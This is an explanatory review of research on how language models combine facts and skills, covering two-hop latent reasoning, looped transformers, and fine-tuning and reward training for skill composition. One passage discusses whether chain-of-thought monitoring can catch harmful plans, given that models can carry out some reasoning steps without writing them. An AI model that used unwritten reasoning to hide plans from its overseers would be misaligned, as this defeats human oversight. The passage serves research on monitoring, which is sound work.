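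The POLCA method divides each change in loss into contributions from different directions in which the parameters moved. It then groups the output digits whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. Grouping by ordinary loss mostly separated the digits by position, and at most 51 per cent of the digits in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, the highest share was 97 per cent. About 36 per cent of the POLCA groups had their sharpest change after step 1,000, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. The comparison of carry shares favours POLCA somewhat, because it makes separate groups for each direction and so has more chances to find one made up almost entirely of carries.

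Kangaslahti and colleagues found similar changes in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where many groups corresponded to grammatical patterns. Along some directions, the loss fell for one kind of noun phrase while it rose for a similar one, so the changes partly cancelled in the average. These results fit Michaud and colleagues' account of smooth average loss, but they do not show that the skills were hidden from prompts, because the researchers did not test whether an intervention could make the model carry digits correctly earlier.

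## Why a model can know two facts and fail to combine them

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained a version of GPT-2 on invented biographies until it correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts, such as a person's birthday or closest friend. It correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions that needed two facts, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" The product rule predicts about 94 per cent if the errors are independent. Nearly all of the model's failure on two-fact questions therefore comes from a step that single-fact questions don't test. Researchers have looked for this step by following questions through the layers of a network.

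### One question through the layers

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while another part works on each token separately and seems to hold most of the stored facts. Until the model writes a token, information can move only from lower layers to higher ones.

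Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* is". The lower layers combine "director" with "*Cape Fear*" and look up Scorsese. A hidden state partway up the stack now represents Scorsese, the bridge entity, although his name appears nowhere in the text. The upper layers must bring that state to the end of the sentence, combine it with "birth year" and look up 1942.

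The question "When was Martin Scorsese born?" contains his name, so the first layer receives it and the model can look up his birth year in any layer. In the two-hop question, the model identifies Scorsese only about halfway through its layers. If it stores his birth year only in the lower layers, it identifies him too late to look up the year. Eden Biran and colleagues tested this idea on pretrained models in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) by copying hidden states from upper layers back into lower ones. This recovered the right answer to as many as 66 per cent of the questions the models had got wrong.

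A written chain of thought has a similar effect, because once the model has written "Scorsese", the name becomes input to the first layer.

### Four kinds of combination

Boshi Wang and colleagues studied the two lookups in *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They trained networks from scratch on invented facts and on some of the two-hop combinations of those facts. The networks grokked, eventually answering new combinations, but only if the training data contained more than about five combinations per fact. Even then, the networks could not combine facts they had seen only individually.

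Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same design to find out which of the two facts causes the failure. Their artificial world has 2,000 entities, each linked to other entities by 20 facts, for a total of 40,000 facts. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus 273,600 combinations of two facts. The researchers kept 5 per cent of the facts out of these combinations. Each of the other 38,000 was the second fact in about seven combinations on average. They trained an eight-layer transformer similar to GPT-2 and tested it on four kinds of new combination.

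| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training combinations | Used in training combinations | Reaches 100%, after a delay |
| Seen only alone | Used in training combinations | Passes 80%, later still |
| Used in training combinations | Seen only alone | Stays near zero |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Stays near zero |

The network had learned the reserved facts and trained for 3.5 million steps, so neither missing knowledge nor a short run explains the two failures. Success depends on whether the second fact had already been used as the second fact in a combination during training. Jiaran Ye and colleagues had reported the same asymmetry in *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025).

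Zhang and colleagues looked for the bridge entity inside the network with the logit lens, which feeds a middle layer's hidden state straight to the output layer to see which token it would produce. By layer 5, the hidden state in the middle of the question pointed to the bridge entity, and the probability of the final answer rose only in later layers. But early in training, at 3,000 steps, the answer became probable before the bridge entity had clearly formed. At that point the network was recalling memorised combinations whole instead of chaining facts.

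The researchers then used a technique called patching to test whether the network represents an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it. In the film example, they would ask for the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, but replace the hidden state at layer 5 with one from a prompt about the director of *Taxi Driver*, who is also Scorsese. If the network still answers 1942, the two states are interchangeable.

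Early in training, patching usually broke the answer. It began to work with states from facts used in combinations at about the time the network started to answer new combinations of such facts. Later, as accuracy rose on combinations that begin with a reserved fact, patching also worked with states from reserved facts. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network did depend on it. The matching times are only a correlation, but they suggest why a reserved fact can come first in a combination. Once it produces the same hidden state for Scorsese as other facts do, the upper layers can use that state as usual.

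### A second fact in the wrong layers

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to how the network learns a single fact. When the training data gives Scorsese's birth year as 1942, his name is available from the first layer, so the lower layers can do the whole lookup. By layer 5 the hidden state already represents 1942, and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so they aren't trained to look up the year. They are trained to do so when the fact appears in a combination, because the hidden state then first represents Scorsese at layer 5. Reserved facts never appear in training combinations, so the upper layers aren't trained to look them up.

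If the upper layers only convert a finished answer, a simple formula should be able to replace them. The researchers fitted a single matrix W such that

final state ≈ W × state after layer 5

For single facts, this worked almost perfectly on examples held out from the fit. For two-hop questions, the match was much worse at layer 5 and improved gradually in higher layers. A fixed matrix can recombine the numbers already in a token's hidden state, but it can't retrieve the bridge entity from another token, which the upper layers still have to do in a two-hop question.

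The researchers also blocked attention in three layers at a time. Preventing the last token from reading the entity in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on single facts. In two-hop questions, the equivalent block cut off access to the bridge entity and reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Blocking attention in the lower layers reduced accuracy on single facts but barely affected two-hop questions.

Both tests show that the upper layers do different work in the two tasks, but they don't show that this difference causes the failures. To test whether it does, Zhang and colleagues trained layers 6 to 8 on the reserved facts, presented as pairs of hidden states like those at layer 5 instead of as tokens. They added no combinations of reserved facts. Accuracy on the two failing kinds of combination rose substantially in fewer than 8,000 steps.

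The product rule still holds if its second factor is the chance that the model looks up Scorsese's birth year correctly from a hidden state in the middle of the network. Asking "When was Martin Scorsese born?" instead measures recall from his written name. A model can always answer that question correctly while the second factor is close to zero.

### Running the same layers twice

One remedy is to use the same layers for both lookups. A looped transformer passes the text through a stack of layers, then passes the result through the same stack again. In Zhang and colleagues' version, four layers run twice, so a fact the network learned from a single statement is available in both passes.

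The first pass must also represent the bridge entity in a form that the second pass can use as it would use the entity's name in the input. Zhang and colleagues compared the hidden state of the bridge entity at layer 5 with the state at layer 1 when the same entity appears as a token. The cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and about zero in the standard one.

The looped network answered 97 per cent of the combinations with a reserved second fact and 84 per cent of those with two reserved facts. With real facts from Wikidata, a public database, it answered 79 and 66 per cent respectively. The researchers chose an unusually dense part of the database, which let them train on 7.2 combinations per single fact. They cite about 0.5 combinations per fact for a well-known set of two-hop questions.

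Looping may not be enough when the training data contains fewer combinations of each fact. Boshi Wang and colleagues earlier succeeded with a network whose two halves share parameters, but they trained it on 12.6 combinations per fact. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used only two or four, and their plain looped network never correctly answered more than 1.2 per cent of questions about entities that had not served as a bridge in training.

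Zhang and Chen then built looped networks that turn the result of the first pass into a token embedding, the list of numbers the network would receive if someone had written the entity's name. When trained to predict only the answers, two of the three versions answered nearly all such questions. When one of those two passed on the raw hidden state instead of the embedding, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent or less, although the first pass still identified the bridge entity at least 99.9 per cent of the time. A network can therefore find the right entity and still fail because the entity reaches the second lookup in an unfamiliar form.

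The standard architecture can also learn to combine reserved facts if the training data changes. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an eight-layer transformer without a loop and showed it each individual fact in two forms. The extra form adds a meaningless token that moves the fact's relation, such as "birth year", to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. The network then combined reserved facts perfectly. It failed if only the reserved facts appeared in the extra form, or if training included no two-hop combinations.

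Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared form connects the reserved facts with the ones the network already combines. It isn't clear how this fits with Zhang and colleagues' account, since the entity is still a written token and the lower layers could still do the whole lookup. The main experiment used only 200 entities and 12.6 combinations per fact, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would work on ordinary text.

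### Facts that a large model has just learned

All of these networks are small, and most were trained only on invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to large models already trained on ordinary text. They used 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and always put the two facts in separate training documents. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

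The researchers fine-tuned four models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but scored at chance when they couldn't. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured the loss and found that the right answer was about as likely as an answer taken from another question, so gradual progress hidden by an all-or-nothing score can't explain the result.

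Balesni and colleagues considered whether models fail because they store the second fact in a lower layer than the first. If each fact were stored in a random layer, the first would be below the second about half the time, so wrong ordering alone should leave accuracy at around 50 per cent. They still tried training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy didn't improve. They also added a training term that pushed the hidden state at layer 10 towards the bridge entity, which links the two facts. The model learned to produce the bridge entity there for the training questions but not for new ones.

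Llama could combine two invented facts if they appeared together in the same training document or in the prompt. When the facts shared a training document, Llama may only have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing.

The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small sets of facts that connect fictional people to real things. In one, a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and the model has to name the language's creator, Martin Odersky. Llama recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, so the product rule predicts that it would answer about 64 per cent of the two-hop questions. It answered about 20 per cent, less than a third of the prediction, but shortcuts can't explain these correct answers because the people are fictional.

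Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact helps so much, but the results from small networks suggest an answer. In all 17 sets, the invented fact came first and the real one second, and the upper layers must be able to look up the second fact. Ordinary text often refers to well-known things without naming them, which may have trained Llama to look up facts about Scala from a hidden state. If this explanation is right, accuracy should fall back to chance when the first fact is real and the second is invented.

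The number of training combinations could also matter. In the experiment with two invented facts, each bridge entity appeared in two single facts and at most one training combination. Boshi Wang and colleagues' networks needed far more, about five per fact, although those networks were much smaller and learned nothing else.

### An answer to say or an entity to use

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) changed facts that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already knew. For example, a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan and then has to name the head of state of that person's country. Llama failed on most of these two-hop questions, even when the second fact was well known. Shi attributes such failures to the way fine-tuning stores the first fact.

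The models recalled the new facts at least 97 per cent of the time. On 213 two-hop questions that started from a new fact, they scored about 30 per cent, compared with 51 to 54 per cent on the same chains with the original facts.

Shi compared hidden states in the layers where the second lookup takes place. After fine-tuning, the model could answer "Japan" when asked about the person's citizenship, but in those layers the hidden state for the phrase that stands for the person's country was no closer to the model's usual representation of Japan than before. The phrase still didn't represent Japan where the second lookup would use it.

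Patching supported this explanation. Shi replaced the phrase's hidden state with the one the original model forms when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28 per cent to 35–55 per cent, depending on the model and how it had learned the fact. Patching in the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. In a separate experiment, Shi trained the phrase's hidden state to match the right one while the model was learning the new fact. Accuracy on the 213 questions then reached 62–71 per cent, without any two-hop questions in the training data.

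Shi attributes the failure to the first fact, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the second. Both can be right, because Shi's second facts were real ones that the models had learned long before, while Zhang and colleagues' reserved facts had never served as second facts. A pair of newly taught facts could have both problems. That would fit Balesni and colleagues' finding that models failed completely when both facts were invented but partly succeeded when only one was, though nobody has tested for both problems in the same model.

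### What the training data must contain

Learning the facts during pretraining, before fine-tuning, might avoid the problem. Karmim and colleagues tested this by adding two-hop statements, which combine two facts, to the pretraining data. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy, and six attributes such as a birthday and a university. One group appeared in both biographies and two-hop statements, while a second appeared only in biographies. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested it on everyone else.

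| Text added to pretraining for the first group | Two-hop accuracy, first group | Two-hop accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts in database notation | 1% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences that name the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences that leave it out | 54% | 1% |
| Two-hop statements in database notation that leave it out | 71% | 1% |
| Two-hop statements of both kinds, in both notations | 76% | 1% |

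Adding only sentences that name the bridge entity did not help. A model that reads "Zinedine's closest friend, Thierry, was born in May" doesn't have to work out who the friend is. If most ordinary text is like this, a model could read a great many related facts and get little practice at combining them internally.

No kind of text helped with the second group. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Practice with two hops did not help with three-hop questions, on which accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent for both groups. Networks with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored 1 per cent on two-hop questions about people from the second group, so model size made no difference within that range.

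Ordinary language-model training might even weaken the ability to combine facts. A language model learns to predict every token, including those in the question, whereas the networks in most of the controlled experiments learn to predict only the answer. Zhang and Chen compared the two methods using the looped networks that pass on the bridge entity as an embedding. When one version was trained on every token, its score on questions with new bridge entities peaked at an average of 78 per cent, then fell to 49 per cent by the end of training. The same version finished at 99 per cent when trained only on answers.

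During the decline, the network still answered every single-fact question about the entities involved and usually still found the bridge entity, but it was losing the ability to do the second lookup. Accuracy on a composed task can therefore fall while accuracy on its parts stays perfect, the reverse of the usual delay. In a variant with idealised training targets, the decline disappeared when Zhang and Chen trained only on the answer in two-hop sentences. They don't know how training on the other tokens damages the second lookup, or whether the same thing happens in large language models.

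Some models also fail when both facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models the birth years of three people, then told them that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33 per cent of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text, scored about 50 per cent, and smaller ones scored close to the guessing rate. If a model either follows the link correctly or guesses, a score of 50 per cent means it follows the link only a quarter of the time. The same models found a directly stated birth year more than 99 per cent of the time.

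The 8-billion-parameter models lost most of their small advantage when Allen-Zhu mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text. These were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions or reason. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B could combine some facts from a prompt. It is about the same size as Allen-Zhu's models, so size alone can't explain the difference. But Llama 3 8B had been trained to follow instructions, and its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B, learned from about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's models. The tasks also differed. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples in pretraining well before the first trillion tokens.

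### Larger models and real facts

The largest models do better, at least with facts from their original training. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results from a test in which models had to answer questions about real facts without writing out any steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, an older model, correctly answered 31 and 7 per cent.

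Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report in *Reading Between the Dots* that Gemini reached 34 per cent on three-hop questions with 300 counting tokens added to the prompt, but only 18 per cent without them. The counting tokens contain no information about the question, but they give the network room for more computation before it has to answer.

Brauer and colleagues also tested two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Without written steps or added tokens, each correctly answered roughly two thirds of a set of two-hop questions, such as what the last letter of an Indian state capital's name is. The second step in such a question is spelling, which the models have probably practised far more, across many names, than any particular fact about one city. When DeepSeek gave the wrong sum for two numbers it had to recall, its hidden states often contained both numbers but not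 their total.

Greenblatt's results are consistent with the zero score that Balesni and colleagues found when models had to combine two invented facts. Real facts appear in many contexts during pretraining, including some that describe an entity without naming it, whereas each invented fact appeared only in a narrow set of questions and answers. Balesni and colleagues also found signs that larger models combine real facts better, although the models may have memorised some of the answers.

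It is unknown how much of the improvement comes from size, because the models differ in both size and training data, and Google and Anthropic publish neither. The small-network experiments show that the combinations in the training data can matter a great deal when size is fixed. To separate the two causes in large models, developers would have to train several sizes on the same text while controlling which entities appear in combinations.

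### Written and latent reasoning

Written steps help most when the facts are new, and small networks show the same advantage. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xinhao Yao and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of artificial world to train networks to write the bridge entity before the answer. These networks combined two reserved facts with nearly 100 per cent accuracy, higher than any of Zhang and colleagues' looped networks. Unlike looping, this method requires training examples that state the bridge entity.

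Models may also need practice to combine facts in writing. When Balesni and colleagues removed the examples with written steps from the fine-tuning data, Llama still learned the single facts, but it became much worse at answering new two-hop questions with written steps. With written steps, the model doesn't have to look up the second fact from a hidden state, but it still has to recall the right first fact and write it down.

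Whether models have to write down their reasoning matters for AI safety because developers hope to detect harmful plans by reading a model's chain of thought. Balesni and colleagues' result with fictional people and real facts shows that models don't always have to. Brauer and colleagues found that large models can carry out several steps while producing only dots or numbers, but were also able to recover most of the intermediate values from the models' hidden states. Balesni and colleagues warn that two-hop trivia may be a poor guide to the reasoning developers most want to monitor, since a model planning something harmful may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt. They recommend testing monitors directly on models that attempt harmful tasks.

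## Training a model to combine skills it already has

In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, Llama needed worked examples of joining facts, which suggests that a model has to practise joining facts separately from learning them. A direct test is to teach a network every part of a task, control how many combinations of the parts it sees, and measure its accuracy on the combinations it hasn't seen.

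### Chains of functions in a small transformer

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, tested 12-layer transformers, trained from scratch, on applying chains of functions to a string. Each prompt gives a string of six symbols, drawn from a set of ten, and names five functions to apply in order. Each function replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed table. Each of the five positions in the chain has its own four functions, plus the option of leaving the string unchanged, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. In the step-by-step format, the network writes out the string after every function. In the direct format, it writes only the final string.

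| Chains in the training data | Format | Accuracy over all 3,125 chains |
|---|---|---|
| 21 chains with at most one function each | Step by step | 14% |
| The same 21, plus 10 random chains | Step by step | 93% |
| 25 random chains | Step by step | 75% |
| 100 random chains | Step by step | 100% |
| 100 random chains | Direct | 9% |
| 2,000 random chains | Direct | 66% |

The score counts each output symbol separately, so guessing scores about 10 per cent. Knowing all 20 functions therefore helped very little on longer chains. Ten examples of chaining, 0.3 per cent of the possible chains, were enough for the model to handle nearly all of them.

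The network still depended on the order of the functions in its training chains. A network trained on 100 random chains was perfect as long as each function stayed in its usual place. When even one function moved to a place where it had never occurred in training, accuracy dropped to about the guessing level. Adding 100 chains with displaced functions to a training set of 21 single functions and 10 ordinary chains raised accuracy to 48 per cent on chains with all five functions out of place.

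As in two-hop questions, intermediate outputs help because each written result becomes input to the first layer. In the direct format, a network that computes function F in its lower layers and G in its higher ones can apply F and then G, but it needs a second copy of one of them to apply G and then F. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that the direct format requires more training combinations by a factor proportional to the length of the chain. They also prove that a transformer with enough layers can solve the task directly, so the failure comes from training rather than the architecture.

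Direct answers did generalise when a chain combined one function that replaces symbols with one that reorders them. In that case, 250 of the 625 possible pairs were enough for 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers speculate that this works because the two functions change different features of the string.

The training data also determined whether the network learned short or long chains first. When the data contained single functions and a few chains, accuracy rose first on short chains. With 25 random chains and no separate single functions, the network did better on long chains first, and with 50 random chains neither clearly came first. In this experiment, the network learned the parts before the whole only when the training data included the parts on their own.

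### Practice with two or three language skills

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with Skill-Mix, the test in which a model must write a short text illustrating several language skills. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on 13,957 texts by GPT-4 that had earned full marks. The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, but the texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of 48 other skills, from fields such as logic and common sense, which the models had practised only one at a time.

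| Skills per text in fine-tuning | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

The figures show how often LLaMA-2-13B-Chat earned full marks on the 48 test skills. Training on single skills nearly doubled its score on single skills but barely changed its score on combinations of three. Training on texts that combined literary skills made it better at combining logical ones, so at least part of what it learned was a general ability to combine skills. The gains on combinations of four and five skills, which didn't appear in any training text, are small.

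Some of the improvement could come from training on more texts, because each row adds texts to the one above. However, in a separate comparison, training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which had three skills, worked better than training on 10,000 texts with one or two. Skill-Mix limits the length of a text, so the models may also have learned to write briefly. GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results, which could favour models that imitate it, but the findings held when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did the grading.

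Examples in the prompt are a less reliable way to teach a model to combine skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that showing a model examples of the simple tasks can lower its score on the composite one. The paper attributes this to models' difficulty in recognising that the task is a composition and matching each skill to the right step. For instance, a model shown some words turned into capitals and others given an "-ing" ending might make only one of these changes to a new word that needs both.

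### Rewards for single functions and for pairs

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate texts that already combine the skills. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times without being shown how to combine them, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* to separate learning the parts from learning to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, with meaningless names. For example, "func_16" removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved problems with the definitions in view. The researchers then deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of its own correct solutions to teach it to apply each function from its name alone.

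In the second stage, the model saw only function names, as in func_2(func_16(x)), and trained on one group of functions. The researchers tested it on nested functions from the other group.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rewards for pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

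The model reached about 90 per cent accuracy on single functions when it was rewarded for them. From that, the product rule would predict 81 per cent on pairs and 73 per cent on three functions, far above the actual scores. Rewarding the model for pairs also raised its accuracy on four functions from about 1 per cent to 15 per cent.

To find out what had been missing, Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the answers to three-function problems. Without rewards for pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, for example by working through only one function, and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After training with rewards for pairs, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and most of its failures were mistakes inside a single function.

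Some of this ability carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved about 17 per cent of problems with three numbers. Training with rewards for single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and training with rewards that included pairs of functions raised it to 35 per cent, although neither kind of training included rewards on Countdown. A model with the same practice on pairs but no basic Countdown skills failed completely.

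Training by imitation did much worse than training with rewards here, although it worked for Zhao, Kaur and colleagues. This may be because their examples came from GPT-4, which already combined skills well, while Llama could learn only from the few pairs it happened to solve.

### Practising steps and practising chains

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the string functions to compare rewards for single functions with rewards for three-step chains. They first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to three-step chains, then trained that same model separately with each kind of reward for 300 steps of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on new four-step chains was 4.8 per cent before reinforcement learning, 14.8 per cent after rewards for single functions, and 42.6 per cent after rewards for three-step chains.

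Single-function problems helped more here than in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because this model had already seen chains. But when Kong and colleagues removed 8 of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning and then brought them back only as single-function problems, the benefit did not carry over well to deeper chains. Bringing them back within chains restored much of the lost accuracy. The same was true of routing, the rules that determine which earlier results go into a later step.

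Outside string tasks, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with rewards on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on them, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two of the skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) took the opposite approach and trained models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that the second needed the answer to the first. It compared these models with models trained on ordinary problems, testing both on chains of three problems.

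| Model size, in billions of parameters | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 69% |
| 8 | 46% | 74% |
| 14 | 70% | 80% |
| 30 | 58% | 78% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison using data structures, the standard ways programs organise information. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3] and give the result. In a chained problem, it has to give the final list after a series of insertions and deletions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30.

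Rewarding single insertions only marginally improved accuracy on chains of insertions. When chains mixed insertions with deletions, rewarding single operations gave little or no improvement, and two other models showed the same pattern. Rewarding chains improved accuracy on chains and preserved or improved it on single operations. The models trained on chains had the same number of training steps as those trained on single operations, so they carried out several times as many operations. That extra practice is unlikely to be the main cause of their higher accuracy on chains, because the two groups did about equally well on single operations when both insertions and deletions were involved.

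### Why skill on separate steps may not transfer

He and colleagues explain the difference with an upper limit on the chance of failing a chain:

P(chain fails) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single-step problems. C is how many times more often a situation comes up in correct chains than in single-step training, taken for the situation where this ratio is largest. For a chain of T steps, C is at least T, so the limit is never lower than T × ε. The limit can be much higher if chains lead to situations that single-step training rarely covers.

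Suppose a model always fails when it has to delete from an almost empty list and is otherwise perfect. If such deletions make up 0.5 per cent of single-step problems, the model scores 99.5 per cent on single-step problems. With independent errors, the product rule would then give a score of 95 per cent on ten-step chains. But if each step of a chain has a 10 per cent chance of being such a deletion, the model completes only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of chains.

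The strings in Yuan and colleagues' study could create the same problem. The first stage used strings of 3 to 10 characters, but one function puts two angle brackets on each side of every character, so a 10-character string becomes 50 characters long. The next function then has to work on a string five times as long as any input in the first stage.

The reverse transfer, from whole chains to single steps, is easier to explain. The first step of a chain is a single-step problem. If an error there always makes the final answer wrong, the error rate on first steps can't exceed the error rate on whole chains. A model that does well on chains must therefore also do well on single steps, as long as the single-step test covers the same situations as those first steps.

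He and colleagues also tried the comparison on a benchmark of software tools. Training on requests that needed one tool call did not generalise well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked for both kinds. This pilot study is weaker evidence about chaining because it used parallel calls, which need not depend on one another's results. It mainly tests whether the model recognises that a request needs more than one call.

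### Structures that are harder to combine

The difficulty of a composed task depends on how its steps connect as well as on how many skills it requires. In He and colleagues' hardest task, building a segment tree, the model must work through separate branches and then merge their results. All the models did almost perfectly on single steps. On whole trees, the accuracy of the model trained on single steps quickly fell to near zero as the problems grew, and even the model trained on whole trees lost accuracy sharply. At a merge, a model has to find and combine results it wrote much earlier, whereas in a simple chain it can continue from the last result.

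Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models learned some solutions before others even when the solutions had the same number of operations. They trained models on Countdown with rewards and represented each solution as a tree. The solution (a + b) × (c + d) has a balanced tree, because each half contains one sum. The solution a − (b × (c + d)) has a deep tree that leans to the right. Models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones, and their performance on right-leaning trees remained fragile compared with other trees of the same depth. This may be because a model writing from left to right has to commit to "a −" before it has worked out what to subtract.

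The model trained with rewards also solved problems with tree shapes and quantities of numbers that had not occurred in training. Success on new shapes is better evidence that the model reuses the parts than success on more numbers, which it could achieve by repeating one familiar pattern.

### What to teach before the rewards

Rewarding a model for combining skills works only if it can already do enough of the task to earn some rewards. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) varied what a model learned before this reward training. Their questions combine facts the model has memorised with facts in the prompt. In one, the model has to find the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember who the partner is. The researchers invented the people and taught their biographies to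 Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model. The model wrote out its steps before answering.

One version of the model learned the two parts separately, from questions that needed only memory and questions that needed only the prompt. Another learned directly from mixed questions. Before any rewards, their accuracy on mixed questions was:

| Fine-tuning data | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a relation absent from the training questions |
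|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Mixed questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

A second table in the paper gives 8 per cent instead of 18 for what appears to be the same test. Whichever figure is right, the model trained on mixed questions did very well on familiar kinds of chain but badly when a relation was new.

Cheng and colleagues then rewarded models for correct answers to 12,800 mixed questions. The model that had learned both parts nearly doubled its accuracy at all three levels. Models that had learned only one part improved much less. Models trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the mixed questions also improved much less, though they had started with scores similar to those of the model that knew both parts. More fine-tuning on mixed questions gave the best results on familiar chains, but training with rewards gave more than twice the accuracy of fine-tuning on chains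 with new relations.

These results seem to conflict with Kong and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on chains prepares a model better than fine-tuning on single functions. They seem to conflict partly because the two studies define the parts of a task differently. Cheng and colleagues' memory-only and prompt-only questions each chain two to five facts, so their model had practised chaining before it received any rewards. It only had to learn to switch between memory and the prompt.

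Kong and colleagues also found that rewards improved performance on new combinations most when the rewarded chains were not in the fine-tuning data, and least when the fine-tuning data already included all of them. Cheng and colleagues' second model was rewarded for the same kind of question it had already imitated, which may be why it gained so little. Their first model had practised chaining and was then rewarded for something new, which is close to what Kong and colleagues recommend.

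The model still has to learn all the parts before reinforcement learning. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of fine-tuning, accuracy on new three-step chains after reinforcement learning was 36 per cent instead of 55, even though the problems used in reinforcement learning included those functions.

### Creating an ability or making a rare success frequent

Researchers disagree about whether training with rewards creates the ability to combine skills or only brings out an ability the model already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training, giving each many attempts per problem. The original model tended to catch up as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that training had only made the model succeed more often on problems it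 could already solve.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model's chance of solving a task in one attempt is 5 per cent before training and 50 per cent afterwards. With 100 attempts, its chance of solving the task at least once is above 99 per cent in both cases. If its chance in one attempt before training were one in a million, even 1,000 attempts would give it only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, so the gap between the model before and after training would remain.

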